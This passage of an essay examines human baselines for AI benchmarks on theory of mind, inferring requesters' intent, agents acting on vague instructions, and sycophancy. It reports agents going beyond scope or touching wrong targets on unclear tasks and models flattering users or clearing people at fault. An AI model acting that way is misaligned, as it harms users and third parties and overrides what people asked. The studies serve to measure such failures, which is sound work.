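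People also did better at fifth order than at fourth, which is odd if each added mental state makes the task harder. Street and colleagues suggest that people may use a different mental process at fifth order. Two or three confusing fourth-order statements would explain the result just as well.

This test is better than the faux pas test in one respect, because half of its statements are true and half are false. Giving the same answer every time therefore scores no better than chance. Google's LaMDA answered "true" to every statement and scored 50%.

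### New models, few human scores

Research from 2026 covers more mental states and stronger models, but most of it has no human comparison group. The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and companies have since released stronger ones.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) retested seven of Ullman's eight alterations, rewritten with new details, on models that reason before they answer, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude and DeepSeek. These models passed most of the items. When the moved object was in plain view, either inside a transparent container or on top of something, every score was zero except for GPT-5's half marks on the transparent containers. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude treated this as a classic false-belief task and answered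 that Adu would look on the chest.

De Haan and colleagues think these items are easy only for someone who can picture the scene. That is plausible, but they tested no people, and people had failed half of the alterations in the earlier study. Their marking was also generous. In one item, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude, with its reasoning turned off, answered that Jake would believe the label. When they asked why, it changed its answer and got half marks. For a fair comparison, people would also need to be asked why and given half marks for correcting themselves.

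*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable to reasoning. It compared nine models, all older than GPT-5, with one another on three benchmarks. Reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts in every pairing on ToMBench, lost every pairing on ToMATO, and had mixed results on HiToM, which goes up to fourth-order beliefs and includes characters who deceive. On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 scored 84% at its lowest reasoning setting and 69% at its highest.

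The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because one used short stories and newer models, and the other used much longer chains of belief. Some of the failures on HiToM may also have happened simply because the models ran out of room to answer. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where that limit would fall. When the researchers stopped a smaller model's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48% to 71%, as one would expect if it had been running out of room.

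*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test, with 8,513 items across 46 kinds of task. The best of 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%. The 49 people in the study built and checked the test rather than serving as a separate group of test-takers. GPT-5.1 generated many of the items from the team's examples, and 42 graduate students then answered them. Where their answers differed from GPT-5.1's, an expert consulted them and revised or discarded the item. This is a reasonable way to catch errors, but it may have removed some items that GPT-5.1 would have got wrong.

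Models did worst on questions about what another person can perceive, with a median score of about 20%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The models may share a systematic mistake, or the questions may be misleading. Scores from people who had no part in building the test would help show which explanation is right.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, replaced stories with a game in which two copies of a model have to pick the same word from a list without communicating. The game relies on Schelling points, which are choices that stand out enough for people to settle on them independently. One copy plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If each knows the other's job, both should choose "stitches", which suits both jobs. If only the tailor knows the other's job, the tailor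 should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of cloth. If neither knows, both should choose "bicycle".

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations, but did poorly in the last one unless instructed to consider what the other player knew. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other 13 models made the expected choice only 20 to 30% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning, which may have helped it.

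Rocca and colleagues did not test people and leave a human baseline to future work. This game especially needs one because the expected answers come from the researchers' own analysis. Two human strangers might not think of "bicycle" either. People would also play with strangers, while each model played with a copy of itself, which is likely to share its quirks. A fair comparison would also pair different models.

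*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers. Each received a flat $70 for answering 153 questions, which could take up to five hours. The benchmark covers much more than theory of mind, including whether test-takers know the limits of their own knowledge and can plan ahead. The engineers scored 66.7, the PhD students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7. Of the 18 models tested, the best scored 66.8 and the median scored 57.9.

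The paper concludes that the best model surpasses human averages, but its 0.1-point lead over the engineers is too small to count as a lead. The paper also compares the best of 18 models with the average of each human group, although the best individual engineer presumably scored higher than 66.7. Comparisons of individual abilities are even less certain because each ability was tested with only about a dozen questions.

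The results for social questions, which include theory of mind and implied meaning, are hard to reconcile. The paper reports that the median model beats the best human group by 26.9% on social awareness overall, but beats people on only one of the abilities tested, recognizing whether it is being evaluated or deployed. That isn't a social ability, so the median model apparently trails people on every part of social awareness while beating them on the total. At least one of these results is probably a mistake, and neither is a sound basis for claims about how well a typical model understands people.

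## Studies of real requests and real intentions

Lisa is a fictional character, so nobody can ask her what she knew about the curtains. Psychologists have also tested how well people understand real speakers, who can report what they were thinking or trying to say. More recently, AI researchers have given assistants unclear instructions and recorded what the assistants did. These studies resemble Priya's request more closely than the stories do, although in most of the AI studies the researchers invented the wish behind the instruction.

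### Guessing what someone was thinking

Empathic accuracy is the ability to work out what another person is thinking and feeling from moment to moment. Some researchers now prefer the term "inferential accuracy" because the skill doesn't require sympathy for the other person. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* gives the example of a poker player who uses it to take an opponent's money.

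Klein and Hodges paid students for accuracy on a version of the usual test, which William Ickes and his colleagues developed. In *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*, Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024) explain how it is scored. The recording stops at each moment when the person on film, called the target, reported having a thought or feeling, and test-takers write down what they guess it was. Independent judges then compare each guess with the target's report.

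In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, partners guessed each other's thoughts. Four judges gave each guess 2 points if it had essentially the same content as the partner's report, 1 if it was similar and 0 if it was different. The score is the percentage of possible points, and men averaged 20% for their partners' thoughts. For ten thoughts, that is 4 points out of 20, which could come from two guesses that earned 2 points each or four that earned 1 point each. This 20% isn't directly comparable to an 80% score on a two-option test, where guessing alone earns 50%, because the partners had to produce the thought themselves.

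Male friends guess each other's thoughts more accurately than male strangers do. Friends also talk more and are more alike, but neither explains the difference, which comes mainly from what they know about each other's lives. That knowledge is most useful when the other person is thinking about another place or time. Priya's colleagues could have the same advantage over crowdworkers when her request refers to something outside the message.

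Strangers have to rely on other cues, and the best one is what the target says. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) reviews experiments that removed parts of the recording. People who only heard the target did about as well as people who could also see them. People who read a transcript did worse than that, but still better than people who saw the video without intelligible speech. This supports using written tests of intent, because most of the useful information is in the words. But transcripts also make the task harder for people, which matters when a model beats them in that format.

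Models have done well on related tasks. Given only transcripts of videos in which people described emotional experiences, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini inferred emotions at least as accurately as a group of 127 students, some of whom watched the videos. Models have also matched professional designers at inferring users' goals and psychological needs. These results fit the earlier finding that models outscored readers at guessing the emotions in social media posts. They do not yet show that a model can work out what a particular person wants done, since a model can often be right by guessing how people usually feel after a bereavement or a promotion.

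Hodges and Kezer found something similar in people. They asked 326 White American students to guess the thoughts of Middle Eastern men in filmed interviews. Students whose guesses were more stereotypical were more accurate, although the researchers had expected stereotypes to mislead them. An earlier study of new mothers had found the same. General knowledge about a group can therefore raise a score without any insight into the individual. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people tend to feel in different situations, so they may benefit even more. Researchers can check how much this knowledge helps by having models and people guess from only a short description of the target and the topic.

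There is also little evidence that some people are consistently better at this test than others. Hodges and colleagues cite at least two studies in which some people did better across several targets, but the targets were in similar situations, so those people may just have known more about that situation. Targets also differ in how easy they are to read, because some say aloud what they are thinking and others don't. A baseline with 500 readers and three requesters would mostly measure how easy those three are to read.

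### Speakers who think they were clear

Misunderstandings can be the speaker's fault. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) asked people to say ambiguous sentences, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", while trying to convey one meaning. Speakers thought that listeners had understood them 72% of the time, but the true figure was 61%. Overhearers who knew the intended meaning did not overestimate how well the speakers had done, so knowing the meaning can't fully explain the speakers' overconfidence.

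Keysar thinks that speakers have an illusion of control, like people who feel luckier when they pick their own lottery numbers. According to the University of Chicago Chronicle, speakers still believed that their intonation had conveyed the meaning even after a warning. They overestimated their success less when the ambiguity was in a single word, probably because they realized that intonation couldn't help.

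Email removes intonation. Kruger and colleagues (2005) had students send each other serious and sarcastic statements by email or as voice recordings. Senders expected the other person to recognize the tone about 78% of the time in both cases. Listeners recognized it 73% of the time, but email readers did so only 56% of the time, not much better than chance.

People are no better at judging whether those close to them have understood them. UChicago News' *Couples sometimes communicate no better than strangers, study finds* reports that speakers were more confident that their spouse had understood them than that a stranger had, even though the spouses sometimes did no better. In a similar experiment, 60 students also overestimated how well their friends understood them. Friends can still have an advantage in guessing each other's thoughts. They know more about each other, but a speaker may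 rely too much on that knowledge and leave out something the friend needs.

The same thing happens at work. The University of Chicago's *All research* page describes a study of hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern did not identify the piece of information that the departing intern considered most important, although both thought the handover had gone well.

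Listeners can be overconfident as well. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their grasp of a speaker's intent more when they listened to Spanish than to a Chinese dialect, because Spanish sounded familiar.

Requesters can reliably report what they meant, but they are poor judges of whether their words conveyed it. Item writers have the same problem because they know the intended answer, so they need readers who don't know it to check whether an item is clear. Human performance can also be a low standard. A system that matched the listeners in Keysar and Henly's study would misunderstand about two sentences in five, so it might still need to ask what the speaker meant.

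### Agents with unclear instructions

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as editing files or booking a table. If it misreads a request, it may delete the wrong thing instead of just giving a wrong answer. Four benchmarks from 2026 test what agents do when an instruction leaves something out.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, which covers the routine work of running software, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. It has 69 families of tasks. Within a family, the files, the tools and the one correct action stay the same, but the instruction comes in 32 versions. These differ in how clearly they state the action and its target, and in whether the work is on a contained system or a shared one. The vaguest versions may say something like "the old one" when several objects fit.

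After each run, a program compares the system's state with its state before the run. It records separately whether the agent performed the intended action, touched a wrong target, or went beyond the necessary scope. A run is a safe success only if the agent performed the intended action without doing either of the other two. Deleting the right branch with a command that also deletes neighbouring branches is therefore a violation, though an ordinary task-completion test might count it as a success.

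Across five combinations of model and software, agents overstepped in 27% to 46% of all runs. The higher range in the abstract, 55.8% to 67.8%, is the share of runs in which the agent acted at all. How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. When agents acted, 67.9% of runs were safe successes if the instruction named the target exactly, compared with 8.6% if the instruction was at its vaguest. The possible damage hardly affected whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones.

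DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes (36.8%) but also the most violations (46.3%), and it almost never asked a question. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, asked a question in 44.5% of runs and had 21.4% safe successes and 27.0% violations. Haiku is the better choice if a violation does more than about 80% as much harm as a success does good, and deleting the wrong database does far more harm than that.

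*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates finishing a task from respecting its limits. It includes a complete version of each of 48 tasks, plus six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. It scores every version against the complete one. The study ran five models in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), for a total of 20,160 runs.

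| Version of the task | Finished | Respected constraints | Both | Both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Without the constraints in the instruction, agents finished as often as before but never succeeded, because they broke the missing rules. In one scheduling task, the researchers removed the ban on using certain information from the instruction. A careful person might guess that some of the information was private, or might reasonably assume it was there to be used. Until people try these tasks, nobody can tell how much of the drop to zero comes from the agents' poor judgment and how much comes from rules that no reader could have guessed.

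Agents could ask questions in this test, but nobody replied. To estimate how much replies would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average score with complete instructions. If an agent asked questions in 30% of its runs, failed all of those, and succeeded 75% of the time with complete instructions, its estimated score would rise by 22.5 percentage points. This method doesn't need a simulated user, but it gives a vague "What do you mean?" as much credit as a precise question, because it treats both as if they had led to complete instructions.

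The harness, the software around the model, also affects how often an agent asks. Across the same five models, agents asked in an average of 26.6% of runs in one harness and 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. A claim that a model knows when to ask is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

An agent can sometimes fill in a detail missing from a request without asking the user. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has 130 phone tasks built around an invented user, Jordan Avery, whose phone holds a record of 3,051 past events. The agent can infer some missing details from that record, but only the user can supply the rest. If Jordan writes "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the record shows which restaurant, but the agent has to ask about the time and the number of people.

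Ning and colleagues score an agent's questions on recall, the share of the necessary details that it obtained by asking, and precision, the share of its questions that obtained a new necessary detail. Suppose an agent booking a table already knows the restaurant but needs the time and the number of people. If it asks only which restaurant and what time, it scores 50% on both. The best of seven models, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks. Its recall was 44% and its precision 66%.

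Telling agents to look for gaps before they started made them ask more questions, but not more selectively. Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0%, while its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. Its task success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, but it also asked more pointless questions. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the user's patience, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

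An agent can also get the right result by luck. Wan, Xu and Zhao (2026), in *EA-BENCH*, therefore distinguish grounded successes, where the agent obtained the facts it needed, from ungrounded ones, where it did not. They altered 63 office tasks by removing information, adding irrelevant material or introducing contradictions, which gave 232 versions including the originals. On the easier tasks with flawed instructions, 22.7% of successes were ungrounded. If Priya's assistant guesses correctly that she wants subfolders, she shouldn't expect it to guess correctly next time.

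Wan and colleagues also compare the number of facts an agent asks for with the smallest number that would settle the task. If one answer makes another irrelevant, the agent needs only the first. In the easier tasks they failed, all nine models asked for too few facts on average. GPT-5.5 played the user, judged the agents' documents, and was also one of the nine models, which might have helped its score.

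| Benchmark | What fixes the intended outcome | How it treats questions | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnderSpecBench | One safe action per family, whatever the wording | Counts runs that end in a question | Checked a sample of the labels for runs without action |
| AM-Bench | The complete version of the task | Gives no reply and estimates what one would be worth | Reviewed the tasks and labels |
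| iPrefBench | An invented user's history and hidden details | Has a simulated user reply, then scores recall and precision | Revised the tasks and ran them to check that they worked |
| EA-Bench | The facts in the complete version | Has a simulated user reply, then compares requests with the minimum needed | Screened the flawed instructions for realism |

None of these benchmarks has a human baseline. Experts ran iPrefBench's tasks to check the tasks and the scoring rules, so their work doesn't show how well someone would do if they saw only Jordan's request and history. The results can show that one agent oversteps more than another, or that an agent does worse when the target is unclear, but not whether agents read unclear instructions better or worse than people do.

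The missing human scores could be surprising. If three branches match "the old one" equally well, a person who guessed would be right a third of the time. A careful engineer would ask which one was meant, and on UnderSpecBench would then score no safe successes and no violations. The engineer would look worse than every agent tested on safe successes, but much better on violations.

### When a language model plays the requester

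Replies from real people are slow and expensive to collect, so many benchmarks use a language model as the requester. One of these is τ-bench, which tests customer service agents. The simulated customer gets a written goal, such as returning an order, and chats with an agent that can change the shop's records. A program then checks whether the records are correct. Two studies replaced the simulated customer with real people.

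In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested one agent, GPT-4o, on 115 shopping tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A company could therefore raise its agent's score by nearly nine points by choosing a more favorable model to play the customer.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, so the simulated success rate averaged 50%. The rate with American participants was 45.2%, close to the simulated average partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer,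 and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

Part of the first gap is probably chance. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably not as hard as they looked. This kind of chance doesn't explain the second gap as easily, because the simulated success rate across all the tasks was about 68%, so the rate on tasks picked for 60% success should, if anything, rise slightly on a second try. But with only three tasks per level, one odd task could account for much of either gap.

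Simulated customers were also more polite, using words like "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and they asked questions about twice as often. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people, who left out information or misunderstood the task, and for 40% of those with simulated customers. A developer who relied on simulation would spend too much time on the agent's own mistakes and too little on helping it cope with customers who make these errors.

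The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a significant difference after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Results with the simulated customer were also less predictive of results with the second group. Researchers building a baseline for intent inference therefore have to describe the people making the requests as carefully as the test-takers. If all the requests come from people whose writing resembles the model's training text, the score may not hold for anyone else.

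Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison with 451 people, 31 simulators and all 165 tasks from the benchmark's shopping and airline sections. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with four models built to imitate users or human conversation, apparently because those models struggled to follow their role instructions.

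The simulators made the agent's job easier. A person might write "Hi, I need help with a return", but a simulator tended to give a name, an email address and an order number at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits improved, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then testing with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

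This matters for iPrefBench and EA-Bench, where the simulated user's answers affect the score. Ning and colleagues told their simulator to answer only what the agent asked, which prevents one kind of unrealistic help. They found that 96.6% of its answers were faithful to Jordan's profile and didn't volunteer anything extra. That shows the simulator followed its instructions, but not that a real Jordan would answer as patiently or would already have decided how many people were coming to dinner.

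The people in both τ-bench studies were playing a part too. They had a written goal and didn't want to return anything themselves. The studies therefore measure how people express an assigned goal, which may differ from how they express their own. Someone working from a script may copy its wording or forget a detail they would remember if their own money were at stake.

### More realism, less control

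Someone writing a story can make the popcorn bag transparent and know how the correct answer changes. Researchers can't do the same with Priya's message, because a reworded version is no longer what she wrote, and she can only guess what she would have meant by it. Ji's and Huang's teams can vary the wording while keeping the intended outcome fixed, but only because they invented the intention. By the standards of truth described earlier, they have stipulated the answer, as they would in a story.

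Inventing the intention behind a request removes some of the evidence that people normally use to interpret it. Someone who really writes "delete the old one" usually has a reason to think the reader will know which one, perhaps because they discussed it that morning. The benchmark has several matching objects and no earlier conversation, so it may make vague requests look harder to understand than they are in an office.

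UnderSpecBench's overall scores also depend on the mix of wordings its designers chose. The benchmark uses each of its four levels of target clarity equally often. Agents would do much better in practice than the average suggests if nine in ten real instructions named the target exactly, and much worse if most were vague. Only a sample of real requests can show how common each level is.

Realistic tasks are also harder to score, because an agent can often satisfy a request in several ways, whereas a multiple-choice story has one marked answer. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures. They also judged a third of the conversations it had passed to be failures or only partial successes. Neither the check nor the participants' judgments can safely be used as the gold label. The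 check accepts only one final state of the records, and later audits found faults in some of the tasks. The participants couldn't see the records, so they may have believed an agent that wrongly told them everything was done.

Comparing a person with an AI assistant is also harder when both can ask clarifying questions. A colleague might interrupt Priya four times a day and never delete the wrong file, while an assistant interrupts her once a day and deletes a wrong file every month. To judge which handles her requests better, Priya first has to decide how many interruptions she would accept to avoid losing a file.

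## How baseline design changes conclusions about alignment

Suppose an assistant identifies the outcome the requester wanted in 82% of file requests. To draw a conclusion about alignment from that score, someone first compares it with a human score and decides that the assistant reads intent better or worse than people do. They then assume that the result holds outside the test. Finally, they draw a practical conclusion, such as that a firm can let the assistant act alone, or that researchers should worry less about misunderstanding and more about the goals AI systems pursue.

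Because the assistant is judged against the human baseline, any error in the baseline affects the conclusion. The same assistant can lead to different conclusions depending on who sets the baseline. If crowdworkers who are barely trying score 74%, the assistant seems to understand people very well, so any harm it does looks like a problem with its goals. If motivated colleagues score 84%, the assistant is slightly behind. If a panel of those colleagues votes and scores 90%, misunderstanding looks like the main problem.

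| Design choice | Effect on the human score | Conclusion it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Weak motivation | Usually lowers it | The model understands people well enough, so the remaining danger is in its goals |
| AI-assisted participants | Moves it towards the chatbot's score, usually up | The model is no better than people at reading intent, but agrees with them closely enough to judge for them |
| Majority vote | Raises it if people make different mistakes | The model still misunderstands people too often |
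| Filtered items | Raises it | Misunderstanding is rare, because the ambiguous requests are gone |
| Missing context | Lowers it for people who would normally have the context | The model can replace the requester's colleagues |

A baseline that is too high or too low can cause problems, depending on its purpose. A human score that is too high protects Priya from an assistant that isn't ready, but it may also lead researchers to work on misunderstanding when the assistant's goals need more attention. Errors can also cancel out. A majority vote of careless people may score about the same as one careful person, so a plausible baseline isn't necessarily sound.

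### Whether misunderstanding is still the main danger

Older warnings about AI were often stories about wishes that go wrong. In one, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. In another, Mickey Mouse orders a magical broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used these stories to explain why alignment is hard.

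In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI more optimistic. He accepted that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to be incapable of understanding people. His argument was about value identification, the problem of finding an explicit function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. A system that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, which would make its knowledge useless to its developers, but GPT-4 gives sensible answers when asked. Barnett thought developers would soon be able to ask a model about any outcome and use its answers as a value function about as good as an ordinary person's judgment. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

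Yudkowsky replied in the discussion under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part is getting an AI to prefer what people want, and that the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes this harder and more dangerous.

Another commenter pointed out that a program can also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, which few people would call progress on alignment. Defenders of Barnett's view answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

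A human baseline can test one premise of Barnett's argument, that GPT-4 distinguishes good outcomes from bad "with fidelity approaching an average human". He based this on what the model is like to use, not on a measured human score. Researchers could give a model and motivated people the same requests and the same information, then check both against what the requesters wanted. If the model did as well as the people, misreading ordinary requests would be no more of a danger with it than with a human assistant. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, so the premise is probably stronger now than in 2023.

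A human baseline is little help in judging whether a model will act on what it knows. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* grants that a system can know what honesty means without being motivated by it. But current models acquire such concepts early in their development, which makes it more likely that the concepts will also shape their motivations. If this is right, a model's good score for reading intent is some evidence of good motives. A human score can't show how strong that evidence is, because people's motives and a model's motives come from very different processes.

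Matching people on ordinary requests also doesn't show that a model's judgment would be a safe target for a powerful system to optimize. Suppose a judge, whether a model or a person, approves 95% of good plans and 5% of bad ones. If half of all proposed plans are good, then 95% of the approved plans are good. But if a system searches for anything the judge will approve, perhaps only 1% of its proposals are good. Of every 10,000 proposals, the judge then approves 95 good plans and 495 bad ones, so only 16% of the approved plans are good.

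Barnett argued that a bar above human level was unreasonable and inconsistent with MIRI's own essays, which discuss capturing the judgments an ordinary person would make. He may be right about the essays, but the calculation shows that the accuracy a judge needs depends on how another system uses its answers, so no human score can determine that accuracy.

A year later, Barnett restated his main point as the claim that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended. This claim is about actions as well as understanding, so asking models what people want isn't enough to test it. The benchmarks of unclear instructions described earlier do test actions, but they lack human scores.

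### Agreement as grounds for delegating judgment

Researchers often use language models instead of people to grade answers, arguing that the model agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied how models flatter people who ask for advice, and used GPT-4o to label the replies. To check the labels, three annotators judged 150 examples for each of five measures. GPT-4o matched their majority answer at least 83% of the time on every measure. After allowing for chance, its agreement with them was at least 0.65, where 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with one another was at least 0.63, by a slightly different statistic.

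A model can pass a check like this and still make mistakes that all favour the same side. For example, a large panel might judge 1,000 disputes in which one party asks whether they were in the wrong, and decide that 500 of the askers were at fault and 500 were not.

| | At fault, but cleared | Not at fault, but blamed | Agreement with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 100 | 100 | 80% |
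| Model | 200 | 0 | 80% |

The person and the model agree with the panel equally often, but the model clears twice as many people who were at fault, and each of these mistakes harms the other party to the dispute. A vote among several people would remove many of their independent mistakes, but asking the same model several times would remove none of the model's. One popular model may also answer millions of people, so its mistakes don't average out across users the way different people's mistakes can.

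The numbers in the table are invented, but real models make such errors. Cheng and colleagues tested eight models on posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. When the top comment faulted the poster, the models said the poster was not at fault 42% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%.

Matching averages can hide an even larger difference. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a charity that fights malaria. Some discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, and others with another participant. When advisers suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 from the model and £35.90 from people. When the researchers put the decision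 to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, so the similar averages are not enough to show that the model could stand in for a human adviser.

Maier and colleagues think the model's suggestions resembled people's because it accommodated each user's point of view during the chat. Someone who delegated the decision without discussing it could get a very different result. Agreement measured in conversation is therefore weak support for letting a model decide alone.

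The format of a question can change a model's answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which formatting changes that preserved meaning shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It also cites a concern that researchers usually score flattery with an automated judge that nobody has checked against human perception. A developer who wants to delegate judgment to a model should therefore check agreement in the format the model will use, and count errors in each direction separately.

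It also helps to test models on both sides of a conflict. *ELEPHANT*, a later version of the benchmark in *Social Sycophancy*, does this with moral conflicts. In 48% of cases, models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong. This test reveals inconsistency without using human advice as the standard. Researchers should still give the test to people, with different readers for each side, because a one-sided account can mislead an honest reader too.

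### Excessive compared with whom?

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with users or excessive flattery, so measuring it requires some idea of how much agreement is normal. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the advice-seeker's past or planned actions 39% of the time. The models' rate was about 87%, which the article describes as 48% higher, meaning 48 percentage points. According to The Decoder, individual models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human rate, so even the least sycophantic model endorsed people's actions almost twice as often as the human advisers did.

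The human advice came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columns, not ordinary conversations, according to an earlier version of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Voters may reward bluntness, and a columnist's readers expect a candid opinion. Neither kind of adviser has to deal with the advice-seeker afterward. Maier and colleagues object that Reddit's norm is to be argumentative, which would lower the human endorsement rate and widen the gap.

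Cheng's team calculated the 39% using only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action, because human annotators couldn't reliably separate implicit endorsement from neutrality. For a typical model, this left 885 of the 3,027 requests. The models and the human advisers may have taken clear positions on different requests, which would make their rates less comparable. The team reports that the models' rate was still higher with the other replies included.

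A second comparison used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. The researchers kept only posts whose top comment faulted the poster and treated that verdict as the human answer, so the same verdicts again served as both the human baseline and the correct answers. This guaranteed that people cleared the poster in 0% of cases, while the models did so in 51%. If new readers had cleared 15% of the posters, the gap would have been 36 points instead of 51. The test conditions also differed, because the models had to give a verdict alone while Reddit users could explain theirs. The researchers report that their findings also held against a baseline of crowdworkers' judgments, which makes it unlikely that Reddit users' habits explain the whole gap.

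The choice of baseline soon became a public dispute. In *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Simanaitis (2026) quotes a letter to *Science* in which the biologist Shaoshuai Meng argues that online comments and expert responses may not capture real social interaction, where people also flatter one another. Cheng's team replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as neutral and objective. They wrote that it is an open question whether advice from close friends would widen or narrow the gap.

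Using friends instead of strangers as the baseline could narrow or widen the gap between models and humans. If friends endorsed an action 65% of the time, models at 87% would exceed them by 22 points. If friends were franker than strangers and endorsed it 25% of the time, the gap would be 62 points. The comparison with strangers matters for a user who wants a neutral opinion, but friends may be the better reference group for an app sold as a companion.

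Maier and colleagues matched the human and model conditions more closely. They recruited human advisers on Prolific, gave them instructions similar to the model's, and had them advise on the same decision in the same kind of chat.

| Human advisers | What counts as affirmation | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-voted Reddit replies and columnists | Explicit endorsement, among replies that take a side | 39% | About 87% |
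| Reddit users who had faulted the poster | Clearing the poster | 0%, by construction | 51% |
| Prolific participants with similar instructions | Explicit or implicit affirmation | 47% | 87% |

The first and last rows are based on different measures and different decisions, so the drop from 48 points to 40 doesn't show the effect of using Reddit. But the better-matched study shows that a large gap can remain when the human advice comes from neither Reddit nor professional columnists.

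The reason for that gap is less clear. Human advisers challenged the participant's plan in only 3% of chats, and the model never did. About half of the human advisers neither affirmed nor challenged the plan, compared with 13% for the model. They also wrote 65 words per conversation on average, while the model wrote 525. Some people may have withheld approval out of honesty, but others may simply have said very little. The second explanation is another form of the weak-motivation problem, and it would make the model look more sycophantic. Paying human advisers for useful advice would help separate the two explanations. Convincing them that the chat was real might also help, since only 60% believed they were talking to a person.

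Even a well-measured excess isn't necessarily harmful. Cheng's team found that, in live chats about real conflicts, people who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends than people who talked to a disapproving one. The study had no group without a chat, so the result doesn't show how either model changed people's views compared with no advice.

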